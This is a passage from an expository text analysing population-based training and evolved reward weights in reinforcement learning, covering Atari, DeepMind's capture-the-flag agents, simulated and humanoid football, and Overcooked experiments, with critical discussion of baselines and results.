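This is encouraging, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from α. PBT also tuned the learning rate and the entropy cost and copied networks between agents, and no experiment held α fixed while doing the rest. The researchers also chose four games on which Feudal Networks already did much better than a simpler agent, so the average may not carry over to other games.

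The original Feudal Networks work drew α from between 0 and 1, but Jaderberg and colleagues started it between 0.25 and 1 because they had found that very low weights rarely worked. The search therefore left out the plain game reward, and the guarantee from the previous section did not strictly apply. PBT could still get close to the plain reward, since 15 successive 20 per cent cuts bring 0.25 below 0.01.

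The outer score can be one that a network cannot train on directly. In translation, one such score is BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches ones written by people. BLEU provides no gradient, so translation networks learn to predict the next word instead. PBT trained the networks this way and selected among them by BLEU. The score rose by 0.52, from 23.71 to 24.23, on the texts used for selection and by 0.35 on the separate test set, so part of the improvement did not carry over. The researchers used a small network and a reduced batch size, and did not present the scores as the state of the art.

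For image generation, the researchers also tried to guard against overfitting the generators to the final measure. PBT selected generators by their Inception score, which uses an image classifier to rate generated pictures, and the researchers used a different classifier to compute the scores they reported.

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) write in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* that PBT has seen little use in the later training of language models, although their own version outperformed independent runs with the same computing budget.

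### Which parts matter

Jaderberg and colleagues also varied the size of the population on Atari. With 10 workers, PBT did worse than random search on two of the four games, but with 20 it did better on all four. Larger populations helped further, with diminishing returns. The researchers suggest using 20 to 40 workers for consistent improvements.

PBT works less well with small populations because it is greedy. If only two or three workers are doing well early on, the others soon become copies of them, and a slower approach that would have done best in the end is lost. Jaderberg and colleagues' slides for a December 2017 talk list a less greedy way of using the population among the items for future work.

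Random search also gets better with more workers, because the best of 80 is usually better than the best of 10. Still, PBT with 20 workers beat random search with 80 on Amidar and Enduro, though not on Gravitar or Ms. Pac-Man.

Another test separated the copying of settings from the copying of networks. On four DeepMind Lab levels with populations of 20, the researchers ran one version in which workers copied and perturbed settings but kept their own networks, and another in which workers copied networks but kept their original settings.

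| Level | Random search | Settings only | Networks only | Full PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-match | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| Water maze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Horseshoe colour | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
| Random-goal maze | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |
| Average | 57.5 | 43.4 | 55.3 | 68.4 |

Full PBT beat random search on all four levels, which supports the researchers' conclusion that the combination matters. They also write that copying networks alone gave some improvement. It beat random search on two levels but did worse on the other two, and its average was slightly lower. With only four levels and no error ranges, these differences could partly be luck.

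Copying settings alone did worst on average, possibly because settings that suit a well-trained network may not suit one that has learned less. For example, a low learning rate can help a good agent refine its play, but it slows down an agent that has barely started learning.

Copying alone did less well in these results than in the two-variable example. In that example, each worker's fixed weights made progress on exactly the part that the other neglected. In a real population, many workers have bad settings, and a good network copied into one of them will train badly from then on.

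Copying networks also spreads lucky discoveries, an advantage that has little to do with settings. If a reinforcement learning agent finds a reward by chance in a random search, only that agent benefits. With PBT, other workers can copy its network and build on the discovery. This may matter a great deal when the goal is sparse. If one vacuum cleaner in 20 happens to find the dock, the others can start from its network instead of having to find the dock themselves.

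The winning settings are also harder to interpret because the lucky agent's reward weights spread together with its network, whether or not they contributed to the discovery. A reward weight that is common at the end of training may have helped, or it may only have been copied along with a successful network.

### A schedule tied to one training run

PBT produces a trained network and a record of the settings that led to it. That record usually spans several workers, because workers copy each other. Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for one Atari population and one population of image generators, and in both, every final agent descended from a single initial agent. Several other lineages survived for a long time before dying out.

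The settings along such a line form a schedule, which can have a shape few people would choose. For translation, the learning rate started low, jumped about a thousandfold and then declined, much like the schedule experts had worked out by hand. The dropout rates rose almost tenfold, fell back to their starting values, and then slowly climbed again.

To test whether changing the settings during training mattered, the researchers took the settings PBT had reached by the end of training on DeepMind Lab and used them from the start. The agents did worse than with full PBT. The researchers concluded that PBT helps by adapting the settings during training, not by finding good fixed values.

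However, the comparison is a little unfair to fixed settings. PBT tends to lower the learning rate as training goes on, so the final value is likely to be too low for a new network, and a better fixed value may exist. But the result shows that the final settings from one PBT run are not necessarily good for the next run.

The same applies to reward weights. A robot vacuum cleaner may need a large reward for progress toward the dock while it is still learning to find it, and almost none once it docks reliably. If PBT lowers that weight from 0.5 to 0.02, a designer who trains a new robot with 0.02 from the start may get one that never finds the dock, because the final weight works for a network that has already learned from the earlier ones.

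Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, show when a single best setting would be enough. They model PBT as a very large population in which networks learn much faster than settings change. Each network then settles into a stable pattern that depends only on its current settings, so every setting has a fixed average score. If one setting has the highest average score and selection is strong enough, the population's average setting moves towards it. Real networks are usually still learning when PBT compares them, so their scores also depend on their earlier settings.

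A designer can reuse the whole schedule instead of just its final settings. Ray's *PopulationBasedTrainingReplay* trains one new agent and changes its settings at the points recorded in an earlier run. This takes far less compute than training another population. But the replay follows the old timetable even if the new agent learns more slowly, and the agent has no stronger agents to copy when it falls behind. For example, the reward for progress drops to 0.02 at the recorded point even if the new vacuum cleaner has not yet found the dock.

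## Evolving rewards for game events: Capture the Flag

The Atari agents of 2017 had a single reward weight for population-based training to tune. For capture the flag, Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind gave every agent a table of 13 reward weights and tuned the whole table by match results. They released a preprint in 2018 and published the final version, *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), in *Science*.

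### The game and its scoring events

The agents played a modified version of Quake III Arena, a first-person shooting game from 1999. Two teams of two each have a base with a flag in it. A player picks up the other team's flag by touching it, and captures it by carrying it to their own team's flag, which must be at their base. Players can also tag an opponent with a gadget that fires discs, which sends the opponent back to their base after a delay. If the tagged player was carrying a flag, the flag drops to the ground. The team that owns the flag can then return it to its base by touching it, or the other team can pick it up again. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

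A program generated the maps, which were indoor mazes or hilly outdoor landscapes, so the agents could not rely on memorised routes. Each agent received an 84-by-84-pixel image of the scene 15 times a second and chose one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. Teammates could not send each other messages.

Each agent therefore makes 4,500 decisions in a match, but there is only one result for the final goal, winning, and it comes at the end. Discounting makes that result even harder to learn from. The researchers used γ = 0.99, which reduces a reward one minute away to about a ten-thousandth of its value. At the start of a match, a reward of 1 for winning is worth about 2 × 10⁻²⁰.

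Quake offers more frequent signals because players score points during the match. The researchers listed 13 events and gave each a positive sign if it helps the agent's team or a negative sign if it hurts the team.

| Event | Sign | Quake's own points |
|---|---|---|
| Agent captures the flag | + | 6 |
| Teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| Agent tags an opponent who has the flag | + | 2 |
| Agent tags an opponent who does not | + | 1 |
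| Agent picks up the flag | + | 1 |
| Agent returns its team's flag | + | 1 |
| Teammate picks up the flag | + | 0 |
| Teammate returns the team's flag | + | 0 |
| Opponent tags the agent while it has the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponent tags the agent while it does not | − | 0 |
| Opponents capture the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents pick up the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents return their flag | − | 0 |

Seven of the 13 events earn no points in Quake's system, including all five that hurt the team. This leaves a gap like the one that led the bicycle agent to ride in circles. An agent trained on Quake's points could let an opponent take its flag without losing points, tag the opponent for 2 points, return the flag for 1, and wait for the next attempt. The researchers did not report an agent doing this, but an agent trained on the points alone would have no reason to stop the opponent from reaching the flag.

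In the evolved version, each agent had its own reward value for each event. The agents had no direct access to the list of events. They received a reward when an event occurred, and their networks also took that reward as an input at the next step.

### The two objectives

Jaderberg and colleagues write the problem as a pair of objectives for each agent p, linked by a third line:

J_inner(π_p | w_p) = E[ Σ γ^t w_p(ρ_{p,t}) ], summed over the steps t of a match

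J_outer(w_p, φ_p | **π**) = E[ P(π_p^{w,φ}'s team wins | ω, π_ι^{w,φ}) ]

π_p^{w,φ} = optimise(J_inner, w, φ)

Here ρ_{p,t} is the game event, if any, that agent p registers at step t, and w_p is the agent's table for turning events into rewards. The agent's other hyperparameters, such as its learning rate, are written φ_p. **π** is the whole population, ι marks the agents drawn from it to play in a match, and ω is the map together with the random numbers used in the game. E is the average over such matches. The last line defines the policy in the outer objective as the one that reinforcement learning produces from the table and the other settings.

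The inner objective has no term for winning, unlike the vacuum cleaner's internal reward, which had one for docking. None of the 13 events is "my team won", so an agent learns to win only to the extent that its table gives captures, tags and returns the right values.

The outer objective also depends on **π**, so it changes as the other agents improve. The researchers matched agents with others of similar skill, which kept most agents' win rates near 50% however good they became. They therefore compared agents by Elo rating, a measure of skill that accounts for the strength of the other players.

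Elo ratings come from chess. To apply them to teams, the researchers assumed that a team's strength is the sum of its members' ratings. If D is the blue team's total minus the red team's, then

P(blue wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A team of two agents each rated 1,100 has a 200-point advantage over a team of two each rated 1,000, and should win about 76 per cent of the time. Only differences between ratings matter, so the researchers fixed the scale by giving one of Quake's scripted computer players, at the fourth of five skill levels, a rating of 1,000.

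### How the tables evolved

The population had 30 agents. For each training match, a program picked one at random and drew three others, favouring those with about an even chance of beating it. An agent that would lose to it five times out of six was about one-seventh as likely to be drawn as an evenly matched one. The program then assigned the four to teams at random. Up to 1,920 matches ran in parallel, and each agent learned from its own experience in them.

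Every weight started at ε times the event's sign, where ε is a random number between 0.1 and 10. The researchers drew ε on a logarithmic scale, so it was as likely to be below 1 as above 1. Their formula has no separate ε for each event, which suggests they drew one value for an agent's whole table. If so, a pick-up and a capture started with equal weights in every agent, and the tables differed only in overall scale. Scaling up a whole table does not change which policy is best, but it does affect learning, for example by making the entropy cost relatively less important.

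From time to time, the program compared an agent with another picked at random. It used their Elo ratings to estimate how often a team of two copies of one would beat a team of two copies of the other. If one agent's estimated win rate was low enough, the program replaced its network, reward table and other hyperparameters with copies of the other agent's.

The preprint gives the threshold for copying as an estimated win probability of "less than 70%". Taken literally, this would include two equally good agents, each with a 50 per cent chance of winning. In the same sentence, the losing agent copies the better one, so the most natural reading is that the better agent needs at least a 70 per cent chance of winning. On that reading, a gap of about 74 rating points is enough to trigger a copy.

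Each value an agent inherited then had a 5 per cent chance of changing by 20 per cent, up or down. The exception was a setting for how often the slower part of the network updates, which the program drew afresh. The agent then played at least 1,000 matches before its settings could change again. A thousand matches is 4.5 million steps, within the range of 1 to 10 million used in the 2017 experiments.

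The 5 per cent rule made this search slow. In the 2017 experiments, every copied setting changed. Here, if each weight had its own 5 per cent chance of changing, about half of all copies kept the parent's 13 weights, and nearly all the others differed in only one or two.

Early in training, the agents' tables gave a large weight to picking up the opponents' flag. Later, this weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for opponents' captures doubled relative to the other weights. The agents also spent more time defending their own base late in training. The researchers connect this with the larger penalty, which is plausible, but the agents' opponents were also getting better at stealing flags, and that alone could have made defending more worthwhile.

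### Results against people

The full system, called the For The Win (FTW) agent, learned from about 450,000 matches, which Synced (2019) equates to roughly four years of play. Synced gives its final Elo rating as 1,600, compared with 1,300 for strong human players and 1,050 for average ones. DeepMind's *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) reports that the agents overtook average humans after around 100,000 matches and strong humans after around 180,000.

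By the Elo formula, two agents rated 1,600 should beat two strong humans about 97 per cent of the time. News reports gave less lopsided figures. PCGamesN put the win rate of all-agent teams at 74 per cent and that of the strongest human teams at 52 per cent, and a report from The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind's AI Agents Exceed 'Human-Level' Gameplay In Quake III* gives 43 per cent for average humans. These are probably averages over many kinds of opponent, and an agent team that often plays other trained agents can't win nearly all its matches.

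The human ratings come from a tournament with 40 people who had experience of first-person games. They played in groups of eight, starting with two practice matches against scripted players. Each person then played seven matches in random teams with other people and two types of trained agent, without knowing which players were which. On average, a team of two humans captured 16 fewer flags per match than a team of two FTW agents. Humans beat two agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams won just 5 per cent of the time.

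The rating for strong humans is the least certain of these numbers. Seven matches per person were too few to rate individuals, so the researchers pooled the top fifth of the players into one group and everyone else into another. The strong group had only eight people. The researchers also chose them by performance, so some may have been lucky, which would make the group's rating too high.

Two professional games testers had more time to look for weaknesses. Unlike the tournament players, they could talk to each other, and they faced the same pair of agents throughout. They started on one complicated map that the agents had not trained on, and after six hours they were winning consistently. They had worked out which routes the agents preferred, drawn maps, and coordinated their runs to avoid those routes. This plan stopped working when the map changed every match. After twelve hours of practice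 in total, the testers won 25 per cent of matches and drew 6.3 per cent.

Some of the agents' advantage came from fast and accurate aiming. They tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for humans, and hit 80 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for humans. When the researchers cancelled some of the agents' successful tags to lower their accuracy to 40 per cent, the agents' chance of winning against scripted players of medium skill fell from 100 to 90 per cent.

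For the 2019 version, Jaderberg and colleagues also trained agents that reacted more slowly because they saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong humans still won only 21 per cent of their matches against these agents, and the testers won 30 per cent.

These matches measured the strength of the whole system, which included a population of varied opponents and a new kind of network as well as the evolved rewards. Working out how much the rewards contributed requires comparing the agents with each other. Differences in reflexes can't explain the results of that comparison, because all the agents used the same controls.

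### Separating the effect of the reward table

The researchers trained four simpler versions alongside the full agent. The simplest, plain self-play, always played with and against copies of itself and received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It learned nothing, and its rating stayed close to 500, the rating of an agent that acts at random. The same agent did learn when trained on Quake's points instead, but its rating levelled off below that of strong humans.

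The other versions added one component at a time. In the table below, the "two-speed network" is FTW's own design. One part of it updates at every step and another once every several steps, to help with memory and longer plans.

| Agent | Trains with | Reward | Two-speed network | Flags per match in "fetch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | itself | win, draw or loss | no | – |
| Self-play with Quake's points | itself | Quake's points | no | 9 |
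| PBT with Quake's points | population | Quake's points | no | 14 |
| FTW without the two-speed network | population | evolved table | no | 23 |
| FTW | population | evolved table | yes | 37 |

In Fetch, a version of capture the flag without opponents, two copies of an agent have five minutes to capture as many flags as they can in mazes they have not seen before. None of the agents in the table had trained on Fetch. Scripted players scored 14.

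Comparing the third and fourth rows isolates the effect of evolving the rewards. Both agents used the same network design, trained in a population, and had PBT copy networks and tune the other hyperparameters according to match results. One agent always used Quake's points, while PBT changed the other's reward table. The agent with the evolved table brought home 23 flags, about 64 per cent more than the other agent's 14.

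That is a substantial gain, although the two-speed network added more, raising the score from 23 to 37. The researchers ran ten thousand matches, so the averages should be precise for these agents, but a second training run might have given a somewhat different result.

Fetch also measures a narrower skill than winning a match. With no opponents to tag or defend against, most of the 13 events never happen, so a reward table that made an agent more inclined to carry flags could raise its score without making it much better in a real match. For full matches, the researchers report that combining all the components worked best, which is consistent with the Fetch result.

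A larger problem is the choice of baseline. The preprint describes Quake's points as "hand tuned" reward shaping, but they are the game's default points for human players, and nobody had adjusted them to help a neural network learn. A learning agent may need a penalty to learn that losing the flag is bad, which a human player already understands.

The evolved agent therefore had at least two advantages over the baseline. PBT could adjust its reward weights, and it started with a non-zero reward or penalty for all 13 events, compared with six for the baseline. Testing an agent with fixed rewards of +1 for every good event and −1 for every bad one would have helped separate these effects. The longer list of events would explain the improvement if that agent also captured about 23 flags, whereas evolution would explain it if the agent captured 14.

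Another useful baseline would have been a table of weights that an expert had spent a few weeks tuning for this network. Without one, the experiment supports the claim that evolved weights can beat a plausible ready-made set, but it does not show that they beat weights carefully tuned by hand. Many designers would want to know whether they do before training a population of 30.

### What the designers still chose

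PBT set 13 magnitudes, but the researchers still chose the list of events, the sign of each one, and the rule for turning events into rewards. The preprint's claim that the evolved reward works by "removing the need for manual reward shaping" is therefore true only of the magnitudes.

The signs of the weights were fixed because PBT changed weights only by multiplying them by 0.8 or 1.2, which cannot turn a reward into a penalty. The 13 events allow 2¹³, or 8,192, patterns of plus and minus signs, and the search covered one of them.

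Most of the reward signs look safe, but some are debatable. For example, an agent tagged by an opponent reappears at its own base, so being tagged might occasionally be the quickest way home when the agent is far away and its flag is in danger. If the penalty for being tagged turned out to be a mistake, PBT could only shrink it, not reverse it. Reducing a weight from 1 to below 0.01 takes 21 downward changes in a row.

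Multiplication cannot change a zero either, so if the researchers had started the evolution from Quake's own points, the agents would never have received a penalty for anything. Starting every event's reward at a non-zero value avoided this, but it also meant no agent could ignore an event completely.

Tuned weights are not guaranteed to do at least as well as the plain goal here, because winning is not one of the events, so the search left out the plain reward for winning. It also left out Quake's points, because seven of them are zero. The evolved agent's better score in fetch is therefore an experimental finding that was not guaranteed in advance.

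The weights also had limited opportunity to change. Agents trained for 450,000 matches and had to wait 1,000 matches between changes, so a line of agents copying one another had at most about 450 rounds of changes. Each weight had a 5 per cent chance of changing in each round, so it would change roughly 22 times on average over 450 rounds, and fewer in practice because a table of weights changes only when one agent copies another.

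A tenfold increase takes 13 upward changes if there are no downward ones. If 22 changes go up or down at random, at least 18 must go up to produce the same increase, which happens about once in 460 cases. Selection can improve those odds by favouring agents with useful tables, but the random changes themselves tend to reduce a weight slightly. An increase followed by a decrease leaves it at 0.96 of its old value, so 11 of each would reduce it by about a third.

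PBT could easily make smaller adjustments. Four upward changes are enough to double a weight, which is about the increase the researchers saw for tagging. If pick-ups and captures started with equal weights, it would take nine changes in the right directions to make a capture worth six times as much as a pick-up, as it is in Quake. PBT could therefore refine a reasonable set of starting weights, but it had little chance of correcting an important weight that was wrong by a factor of a hundred.

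An event's value for winning depends on the score and the time left, but the table gives it the same reward throughout the match, whatever weights PBT sets. For example, a team that is one flag ahead with ten seconds to go gains almost nothing from another capture and has every reason to defend.

The discount factor γ stayed at 0.99 throughout, so the reward for a capture ten seconds away counted for 22 per cent of its full value, and for one thirty seconds away about 1 per cent. The capture reward therefore gave little incentive to an agent setting out across the map for the opponents' flag, and the agent needed the reward for picking up the flag to draw it there. The best size for the pickup reward depends partly on γ, which the researchers chose.

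The agents did learn tactics that no event rewarded directly, such as waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear and following a teammate who was carrying it. The people who wrote the list of events didn't have to describe how to play. They only had to identify which events mattered and which side each one favoured, which was easy for a game with clear rules and a scoreboard. DeepMind's description of the agents as learning from "a single reinforcement signal per match", whether their team won, is accurate only for the outer loop. The networks themselves learned from 13 events that people had already sorted into good and bad.

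## Letting reward weights change during training: simulated football

In capture the flag, the weight on the reward for picking up the flag fell as the agents improved. A reward that helps a beginner can hinder an expert, so the best weights may change during training.

Suppose a football agent earns 1 for a goal and w for every metre it runs towards the ball. The ball is ten metres away, and a teammate is about to reach it. Running at the ball earns 10w. Waiting in open space for a pass earns nothing immediately, but raises the chance of a goal by p. Beginners can't pass, so p is close to zero, and running at the ball is the better choice at any positive weight. It also teaches them to reach the ball. Once both teammates can pass, p might be 0.2. Running still earns 0.5 if w is 0.05, so the agent keeps chasing the ball, but it earns only 0.1 if w is 0.01, which makes waiting for the pass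 better.

One fixed weight will do for the whole of training if 0.01 is enough to teach a beginner to reach the ball, but if a beginner needs 0.05, the weight has to fall at some point. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) used population-based training to make that adjustment, applying the design from capture the flag to simulated two-against-two football.

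### Four rewards, four discount factors

Each player is a sphere with two fixed arms and a box for a head. It can accelerate forwards or backwards, turn and jump, and it kicks by spinning so that an arm hits the ball. Players pass through each other, so there are no fouls. They choose an action 20 times a second, and a match ends at the first goal or after 45 seconds.

The internal reward has four terms:

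- a reward when the agent's team scores;
- a penalty when it concedes;
- the player's speed towards the ball, which counts as zero when the player is moving away;
- the ball's speed towards the centre of the opponents' goal.

The first two terms fully cover the result of a match, because the first goal decides it. The other two are shaping terms. The one for running towards the ball has the same flaw as the bicycle agent's reward for progress, because the player loses no reward by backing away. The term for the ball's speed, as the researchers define it, can be negative, so a ball rolling back takes away roughly as much reward as it earned on the way forward.

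Neither shaping term rewards teamwork. Liu and colleagues chose simple individual rewards because rewards for cooperation are hard to design, and they warn that even these would lead to degenerate behaviour if badly scaled.

They also gave each term its own discount factor. At 20 decisions a second, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces a goal ten seconds away to 13 per cent of its value, while 0.999 leaves 82 per cent. A patient agent is therefore more likely to work towards a goal. But if the same factor of 0.999 applies to every term, the agent also has to predict how much running it will do over the next minute, which makes learning harder. With separate factors, it can look far ahead for goals and only a moment ahead for running:

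internal return = Σ_j α_j Σ_t γ_j^t r_{j,t}

Here r_{j,t} is the value of term j at step t, α_j is its weight and γ_j is its discount factor. The critic, the part of the agent that predicts future reward, makes a separate prediction for each term, which the researchers call a channel.

### How the weights evolved

The population had 32 agents. The program drew four at random for each match, so agents played with and against a variety of others. It updated their Elo ratings from the results, in small steps because single results were noisy. As in capture the flag, an agent copied the network of a randomly chosen rival if its expected win rate against that rival was low enough. The threshold here was 47 per cent, which corresponds to a gap of about 21 rating points.

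The copying step differed in that, for each setting, including the reward weights, the weaker agent had an even chance of keeping its own value instead of taking the stronger agent's. It could therefore copy a strong network without copying all of its reward weights, which made a weight somewhat less likely to spread just because it belonged to a lucky agent. Each setting then had a 10 per cent chance of moving up or down by 20 per cent.

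These changes were rare. An agent had to process 2 billion frames of experience before its first comparison and another 400 million before each later one. That allows about 120 comparisons in 50 billion frames, so each weight would change randomly at most about 12 times on average. Agents started with different settings, so some of the movement in the weights probably came from selection among the starting values.

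The weight on running at the ball quickly lost importance relative to the others. The penalty for conceding fell towards zero early in training and rose again towards the end. Liu and colleagues interpret this as agents learning first to score and later to defend.

The outer score treated scoring and conceding alike. In the Elo update, a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so turning a draw into a win is worth as much as turning a loss into a draw. Yet agents with almost no penalty for conceding, which barely distinguish a loss from a draw, did well early on. Perhaps beginners had so little control over whether they conceded that the penalty mostly added noise. The opponents' growing skill might explain why the penalty later rose, as it might for the penalty on captures in capture the flag.

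The discount factors for scoring, conceding and the ball's speed towards the goal rose, so agents looked further ahead for these rewards. But agents soon came to consider only short-term returns from running at the ball.

A lower discount factor also weakens a reward term that applies at every step. A steady reward of 1 per step adds up to a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99 but 10 at γ = 0.9. In the agents with separate discount factors, the reward for running at the ball could therefore lose influence even if its weight stayed the same.

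### From chasing to passing

The agents' behaviour changed over the same period. Early in training, they learned to run at the ball as fast as they could, and teammates crowded around it. The share of time that teammates were at least five metres apart fell at first, then rose as the agents learned to spread out. Their average speed towards the ball gradually declined.

The total number of passes hardly changed, but passes of more than ten metres became much more common. Long interceptions did not become much more common, though they probably would have if the agents had only learned to kick harder. By the end, long passes were as frequent as long interceptions.

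Liu and colleagues tested passing directly by setting up a situation in which it should be useful. One player had the ball, two opponents stood in front of it, and its teammate waited on the left or the right. They ran 100 five-second trials for each side, with the same agent at two stages of training. After 5 billion steps, the agent made no successful passes with the teammate on one side and 31 on the other, while opponents made 100 and 90 interceptions. After 80 billion steps, the agent made 76 and 56 successful passes, and opponents made 24 and 27 interceptions.

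The researchers also gave agents false information about the position of the ball or another player, and measured how much the agents' choice of action changed. The ball's position mattered most throughout training. From about 5 billion steps, the other players' positions had a growing effect, and the teammate's mattered more than either opponent's.

Together, these measurements are good evidence that the agents learned to take their teammates into account. No term rewarded passing itself, although a long pass upfield earns the reward for moving the ball towards the goal.

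### Measuring the agents against a circle of opponents

The game had no human players or scripted opponents to serve as a standard, so Liu and colleagues used ten teams they had trained earlier. In a million matches between these teams, the results for three of them formed a cycle. Team A won or drew 59.7 per cent of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1 per cent against C, and C won or drew 65.3 per cent against A.

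An Elo ranking can't represent circular results. It ranked B first and A fifth, which made B the favourite even though A usually won or drew when they met. The researchers therefore used Nash averaging, which treats choosing a team as a game between two players. Each player picks a team, and the method finds the mix of teams that no other choice can beat on average. Adding copies of an existing team doesn't change the Nash averaging result, whereas adding weak opponents can inflate the Elo rating of whichever team beats them.

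Only A, B and C had any weight in this mix. The researchers scored new agents by their expected goal difference against these three teams, weighted by each team's share of the mix.

They then added the parts of their method one at a time. Evolution improved the agents quickly once copying began at 2 billion steps. The two shaping terms helped most early in training, when they let agents soon start beating an opponent that acted at random. Giving the critic a memory let agents match the three evaluation teams after 22 billion steps instead of 35 billion.

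Agents with separate channels learned faster but finished lower against the evaluation teams. They reached a goal difference of 0.2 after 15 billion steps, compared with 35 billion for agents without them. Yet an agent with separate channels had the highest Elo rating in a tournament of 50,000 matches between five of the new teams. Liu and colleagues take the difference between the two results as a sign that the training population was less varied than the evaluation teams. Judging by their list, the tournament also left out the agent that had finished higher against the evaluation teams.

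So separate discount factors clearly sped up learning in this experiment, but it is uncertain whether they produced better players in the end.

### Did the changing weights cause the teamwork?

Liu and colleagues write that shaping rewards tend to lead to worse policies, and that evolution mitigates this by adjusting the rewards' importance. The timing is consistent with this claim, since the reward for running at the ball lost weight while the agents stopped crowding around it. But testing the claim would require agents trained on the same four terms with fixed weights, and the researchers reported none. They compared agents with and without evolution only when neither had shaping.

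Without that control, we can't rule out that the agents would have stopped chasing the ball even with fixed reward weights. In the example at the start of this section, an agent with a fixed weight of 0.01 chases the ball as a beginner and waits for a pass once its teammate can deliver one. Goals have become easier to score, so the same reward for running has less influence on its choice. Evolution also changed learning rates and discount factors and copied winning networks across the population. Any of these could have improved the agents' play without a change in the reward weights.

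Repeated runs could help show which reward weights matter, because a weight that matters should change in a similar way each time. Liu and colleagues make this argument, and they trained one version of their agent three times. The two settings they report as consistent are the critic's learning rate and the entropy cost, and neither is a reward weight.

The study therefore supports the weaker conclusion that agents given simple individual rewards can learn to pass when match results guide the reward weights. A direct test would keep the population, the copying and the tuning of other settings, but hold the four reward weights at their starting values in one run and at their late values in another. If either run produced teams as good as the original ones, changing the weights during training was unnecessary.

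### Shrinking the shaping by hand

An earlier study of competitive games did include a control of this kind, for a much simpler schedule. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated bodies to wrestle, race and take penalty kicks. At first, the agents learned from shaping rewards for basic skills such as standing and moving forwards. The researchers then faded these out:

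reward at step t = α × shaping reward + (1 − α) × match result

The match result counts only at the last step. The factor α falls linearly to zero, usually over the first 10 to 15 per cent of training, after which agents learn only from wins and losses.

For comparison, Bansal and colleagues trained agents that kept the full shaping reward throughout, along with the reward for the match result. The agents whose shaping had faded clearly beat them in sumo and penalty kicks. With permanent shaping, the sumo wrestlers just stood up and moved to the centre of the ring, and the penalty taker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it.

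A two-legged wrestler earned 5 for every step it stayed upright and 1,000 for winning. With a discount factor of 0.995, standing forever would be worth 5/0.005 = 1,000, as much as an immediate win. Real matches end, so standing was worth less than this, but still enough to compete with winning.

This is stronger evidence for changing a weight than the football study provides. But the fixed reward was large and untuned, and a much smaller fixed reward might have worked as well as the fading one.

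Fading takes little compute because it needs only one agent and one schedule. It also removes the designer's shaping from the reward by the end of training, although the agent may keep habits learned from it. The designer still has to decide when the shaping should reach zero, and the right time can vary between versions of the same task. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used fading in a game based on Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare and serve onion soup. Serving a soup earned a reward of 20. Smaller rewards for putting an onion in a pot, fetching a dish and picking up the soup fell linearly to zero.

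Carroll and colleagues set the fading of the shaped reward by hand even in their population-based training. They used a population of three agents to tune learning settings such as the learning rate, but chose when the shaping ended separately for each kitchen.

| Kitchen | Shaping reaches zero (million steps) | Training per agent (million steps) | Share of training with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
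| Cramped Room | 3 | 8 | 38% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 5 | 11 | 45% |
| Counter Circuit | 4 | 6 | 67% |
| Coordination Ring | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| Forced Coordination | 7 | 8 | 88% |

The shaping lasted longest in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve a soup alone.

Designers still change rewards by hand in recent work. *Emergent collective intelligence from massive-agent cooperation and competition* (2023) describes three training phases for a strategy game. The first gives detailed rewards for basic skills, and the last gives only 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In *HARL-A* (2025), four-legged robots learn sumo in three stages. The first stage rewards them for walking and reaching a target, and the last rewards them for pushing opponents out of the ring.

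*Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman* (2024) reduces the reward for exploring as the agent's performance improves, rather than on a fixed schedule, so an agent that learns slowly keeps the reward for longer. Pommerman is a game in which players place bombs to clear paths and eliminate opponents. This is a very small outer loop. It adjusts one number, in a direction the designer fixed in advance, so it could not lower a weight and then raise it again, as the football population did with the penalty for conceding.

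Research on Overcooked suggests that shaping weights also matter when agents work with unfamiliar partners. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, paired agents with partners that had the same goal but had trained on different weights. The researchers built teams of agents that vote on each move. Teams whose voters had trained on ten different sets of weights, chosen by the two best methods, earned 62 to 119 per cent more from served dishes than teams whose voters had all trained on the same set. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, varied the weights on game events to produce partners with different habits in the same kitchen.

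Shaping can therefore affect which of several workable strategies an agent learns, as well as how fast it learns. The agent might keep that strategy after the shaping fades to zero, but neither study compared fixed weights with fading ones.

### Humanoid football

Two years later, many of the same researchers moved the game to humanoid bodies with 56 controllable joint movements in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021). They kept the evolved reward weights and the separate discount factors, but used 16 players per population instead of 32 and ranked them by Nash averaging instead of Elo.

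The humanoids first learned to move by imitating recordings of people, then practised drills such as dribbling and shooting. During matches, training penalised them for straying too far from the skills learned in the drills. Population-based training tuned the strength of this penalty as well as the reward weights.

Like the simpler players, the humanoids first crowded around the ball and later divided the work. This teamwork developed even though the reward for moving towards the ball remained influential. In one sequence of play that the researchers analysed, that term still made up most of a fully trained player's expected reward. The term's name, "closest-velocity-to-ball", suggests that only the teammate nearest the ball received it, which would discourage crowding whatever its weight.

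The researchers trained three populations for each of four versions of the method. Without the two shaping rewards, players scored goals but moved slowly and couldn't get up after a fall. Without the drills, some players rolled across the pitch, and others fell on the ball and hit it with their hands. As in the earlier study, no version kept the same rewards at fixed weights, so the question about that study remains open.

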